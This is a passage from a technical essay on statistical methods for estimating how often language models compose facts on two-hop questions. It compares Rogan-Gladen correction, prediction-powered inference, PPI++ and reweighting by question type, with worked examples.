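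The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0.78 here. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that labels at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, so at a J of 0.2 an error of 2 percentage points in the observed share becomes an error of 10.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the ratio labelled only 8% of questions as composed, the corrected share would be −2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) got negative rates in three of four cases on one dataset, where its estimate of specificity was based on three examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but a negative estimate may be a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong, and replacing it with zero removes that sign.

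The formula can't correct a score when the method flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. Similarly, a probe that can't detect a model's bridge entities would put the share of composed answers at zero, whatever the true share.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The ratio's published error rates come only from clear cases. Suppose that, over all the model's right answers, the ratio's actual sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 75%, and that the model composed facts for 15% of them. The ratio would then label 33% as composed, and correcting that figure with the published rates would give 30%, twice the true share.

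Error rates can also vary by relation type. A probe might detect a country whenever a prompt mentions a landmark, giving many false positives, but seldom detect a year by chance. Using one specificity for the whole benchmark would then overcorrect the score for one type and undercorrect it for the other. These errors cancel only if the benchmark has the same mix of types as the questions used to measure the error rates.

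Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in an automatic scorer that detects unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer agreed with a reference model on 92% of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. Crayton had only 48 responses for each way of prompting and could not show statistically that the rates differed, so researchers need many labelled examples of every type to find out whether one correction works for all of them.

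The measured error rates also depend on the sample. Under one prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were right on responses that Crayton had chosen partly for their difficulty, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. A sample of clear cases should make a method look too good.

Finally, the rates should be measured only on right answers, because accuracy by composition counts only those. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, decoding found capital cities in Kimi K2 on 79% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. Sensitivity measured on both together would be too low for the right answers, so the correction would overstate composition.

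### Checking a random sample with interventions

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume that the error rates carry over. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for combining many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. Here the cheap predictions would be probe labels on all the right answers, and the expensive measurements would be interventions, such as bridge swaps, on a random sample of them. In its simplest form, with Ŷ for the probe's label and Y for the intervention's (1 for composed, 0 for shortcut):

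composed share = mean of Ŷ on the unchecked answers − mean of (Ŷ − Y) on the checked sample

Suppose a probe with LLaMA 2 7B's error rates labels 2,000 right answers and classifies 21.3% of them as composed. Researchers then use both the probe and interventions to label another 200 right answers, chosen at random from the same benchmark. The probe classifies 43 of these as composed and the interventions identify 30, so the probe's share is too high by 13 in 200, or 6.5 points. The corrected estimate is 21.3 − 6.5 = 14.8%. This correction requires only the probe's average error, not its sensitivity or specificity, and the researchers measure that error on the benchmark they want to score.

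An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

standard error = √(variance of Ŷ ÷ n + variance of (Ŷ − Y) ÷ m)

Here n is the number of unchecked answers and m is the number checked. In the example, the interval extends 4.7 points on either side of the estimate. Using the 200 interventions without a probe would give 4.9 points, so the probe barely narrows the interval.

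A refined version, PPI++, uses the probe better by giving it a weight λ:

composed share = mean of Y on the checked sample + λ × (mean of Ŷ on the unchecked answers − mean of Ŷ on the checked sample)

A λ of 0 ignores the probe and a λ of 1 gives the simple version. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.54 here. They also prove that in large samples the simple version is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same checked answers. Their formulas, applied to the example, give these margins:

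| Method | Checked answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions alone | 200 | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | the same 200 | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | the same 200 | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | the same 200 | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,000 composed and 1,000 shortcut questions on invented facts | ±3.1 points |

With PPI++, 200 interventions and a probe give about the same precision as 344 interventions alone. The methods differ more as the labels get worse. In Chen and colleagues' test with real human preferences and mediocre judges, PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide.

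The last row of the table has the smallest margin because invented facts can supply many questions whose route is known. That margin covers only sampling error. The probe may also behave differently on invented facts, and the resulting error could be much larger.

Researchers disagree about which method is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike the alternatives, it stays unbiased when the share of composed answers differs between the checked questions and the benchmark. This requires the probe's error rates to depend only on the true route, which seems unlikely for bridge entities as different as countries and years. If the checked questions are a random sample of the benchmark, the two shares don't differ systematically, and prediction-powered inference looks like the better choice.

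If researchers use Rogan-Gladen with invented facts, they should divide the questions unevenly between known shortcuts and known composed questions. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for example ten questions of each kind, to estimate which error rate contributes more to the uncertainty. When few answers are composed, the false alarm rate contributes more. At LLaMA 2 7B's rates, the best mix is about five known shortcuts for every known composed question.

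Researchers also don't need to intervene on every question with equal probability. Chen and colleagues describe an extension for error rates that vary from item to item. Researchers predict the route from the probe's label and features such as the relation type, then correct the predictions for the questions they check by intervention. They divide each correction by that question's chance of being checked, so a correction from a question with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times. This weighting could let them check more of the questions whose ratio is close to zero, where the label is least certain, without biasing the average.

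Accuracy by composition is the composed share multiplied by the raw accuracy. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and composed 14.8% of its correct answers has an accuracy by composition of 8.9%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points from PPI++.

All of this assumes that the intervention labels every question correctly. If the bridge swap changes the answer on only 73% of the composed questions, as it did on Zahedi and colleagues' one-hop questions about capitals, the estimate will converge on 11% instead of 15%, however large the sample. Researchers could correct the swap's errors with the Rogan-Gladen method, using questions where the route is known, but they would again have to assume that error rates carry over from one set of questions to another.

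### Comparing two models

If a probe has the same error rates on two models, uncorrected labels understate the difference between the models' composed shares but don't change which share is larger. The observed difference is J times the true one, so when J is 0.78, a true difference of 10 points appears as about 8 points.

When a probe's error rates differ between models, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. Suppose two models each compose 15% of their right answers, and a probe has 88% sensitivity on both but a specificity of 90% on the first and 80% on the second. The probe would label 22% of the first model's right answers as composed and 30% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 15% and 26%, which widens the false difference.

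*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, again with language models as graders. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The two graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 to 0.53) than Gemma's (J of 0.09 to 0.18), and their raw grades wrongly put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that ruled out a tie.

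Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate samples got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals, before trusting any comparison. This check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the correction with shared error rates again put Gemma clearly behind.

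This matters for two-hop questions because probe quality probably varies with the model. Larger models may represent bridge entities in forms that are easier or harder to decode, and a probe has to be retrained for each model. A claim that one model composes more than another therefore needs a checked sample from each. Crayton's results suggest that this sample has to be fairly large. When error rates were measured on 48 responses per condition, correction changed an apparent difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The difference according to the reference labels was 7.0 points.

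### Reweighting by question type

Reweighting needs no access to a model's internals. Researchers measure latent composability for each type of question on a dataset that resists shortcuts, then average the types with chosen weights:

reweighted score = Σ (weight of type) × (composability on that type)

GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES depends heavily on how the question types are weighted. The co-occurrence filter left 6,975 questions that go through a year and only 166 that go through a country, so the model's overall score of 7.6% is close to its 5.7% on year questions. It scores 84.5% on country questions, and giving the two types equal weight makes the overall score (5.7 + 84.5) ÷ 2, or 45%. Each overall score is an average over a different mix of questions, so neither is the model's true ability.

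The natural weights are the shares of each question type in the benchmark being corrected. If the intermediate answer were a country in 70% of its questions and a year in 30%, GPT-4o's expected score from composition would be 0.7 × 84.5 + 0.3 × 5.7 ≈ 61%. A raw score of 75% would then suggest that shortcuts, or facts easier than those in SOCRATES, account for the other 14 points.

However, the 84.5% comes from a narrow set of questions. In 123 of the 166 country questions, the answer is a national anthem, usually that of the country where a university is located. A model may be much better or worse at questions that go through a country to its capital or currency. The researchers checked whether missed co-occurrences had inflated the figure by removing country questions whose head and answer entities appeared together in Google Search results. Composability fell by only about 3% in relative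 terms, averaged over the five models with enough questions left.

Reweighting also gives every question of a type the same label. It can estimate an average, but if a model composes on obscure songs and uses memorised links for famous ones, reweighting can't separate the two cases unless the question types distinguish famous songs from obscure ones. Item labels can in principle separate them, though with the errors described above. The two approaches also combine well, since question type is an obvious feature to include in Chen and colleagues' version for varying error rates.

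### Using corrected scores

For closed models, outsiders can use only answer-based filters and reweighting. The SOCRATES study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro using only their answers. Developers could label their own models' answers and publish the share reached by composition, but outsiders could not verify it without access to the model's internals. They could at least compare it with the model's accuracy on shortcut-resistant questions of the same types. A developer that claimed 50% accuracy by composition on questions whose intermediate answer is a year would have to explain a score of 6% on that type in SOCRATES.

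SOCRATES, *ImplicitHop* and Greenblatt's questions use filters or careful question design to address shortcuts, and none reweights its scores by internal labels. Yang, Sun and colleagues had such labels for eight models but didn't use them to correct a score.

Papers that report a corrected score should also report the raw one. The raw score depends only on the answers, so other researchers can reproduce it exactly, while the corrected score would change with a new probe even if the model stayed the same. The corrected score is useful to a developer who edits facts, because it matters to them whether the model composed facts or used a shortcut, but the raw score is enough for someone who only wants a right answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* kept its raw rates as the main result because its correction was unusable on one of its datasets.

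Fiedler's checklist for automatic grading applies here with little change. A report should name the correction method, say whether the models shared error rates, and give sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals. It should say which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. For two-hop questions, it should also state which questions the denominator includes, because in the example of 100 questions that choice alone changed the score from 20% to 33%.
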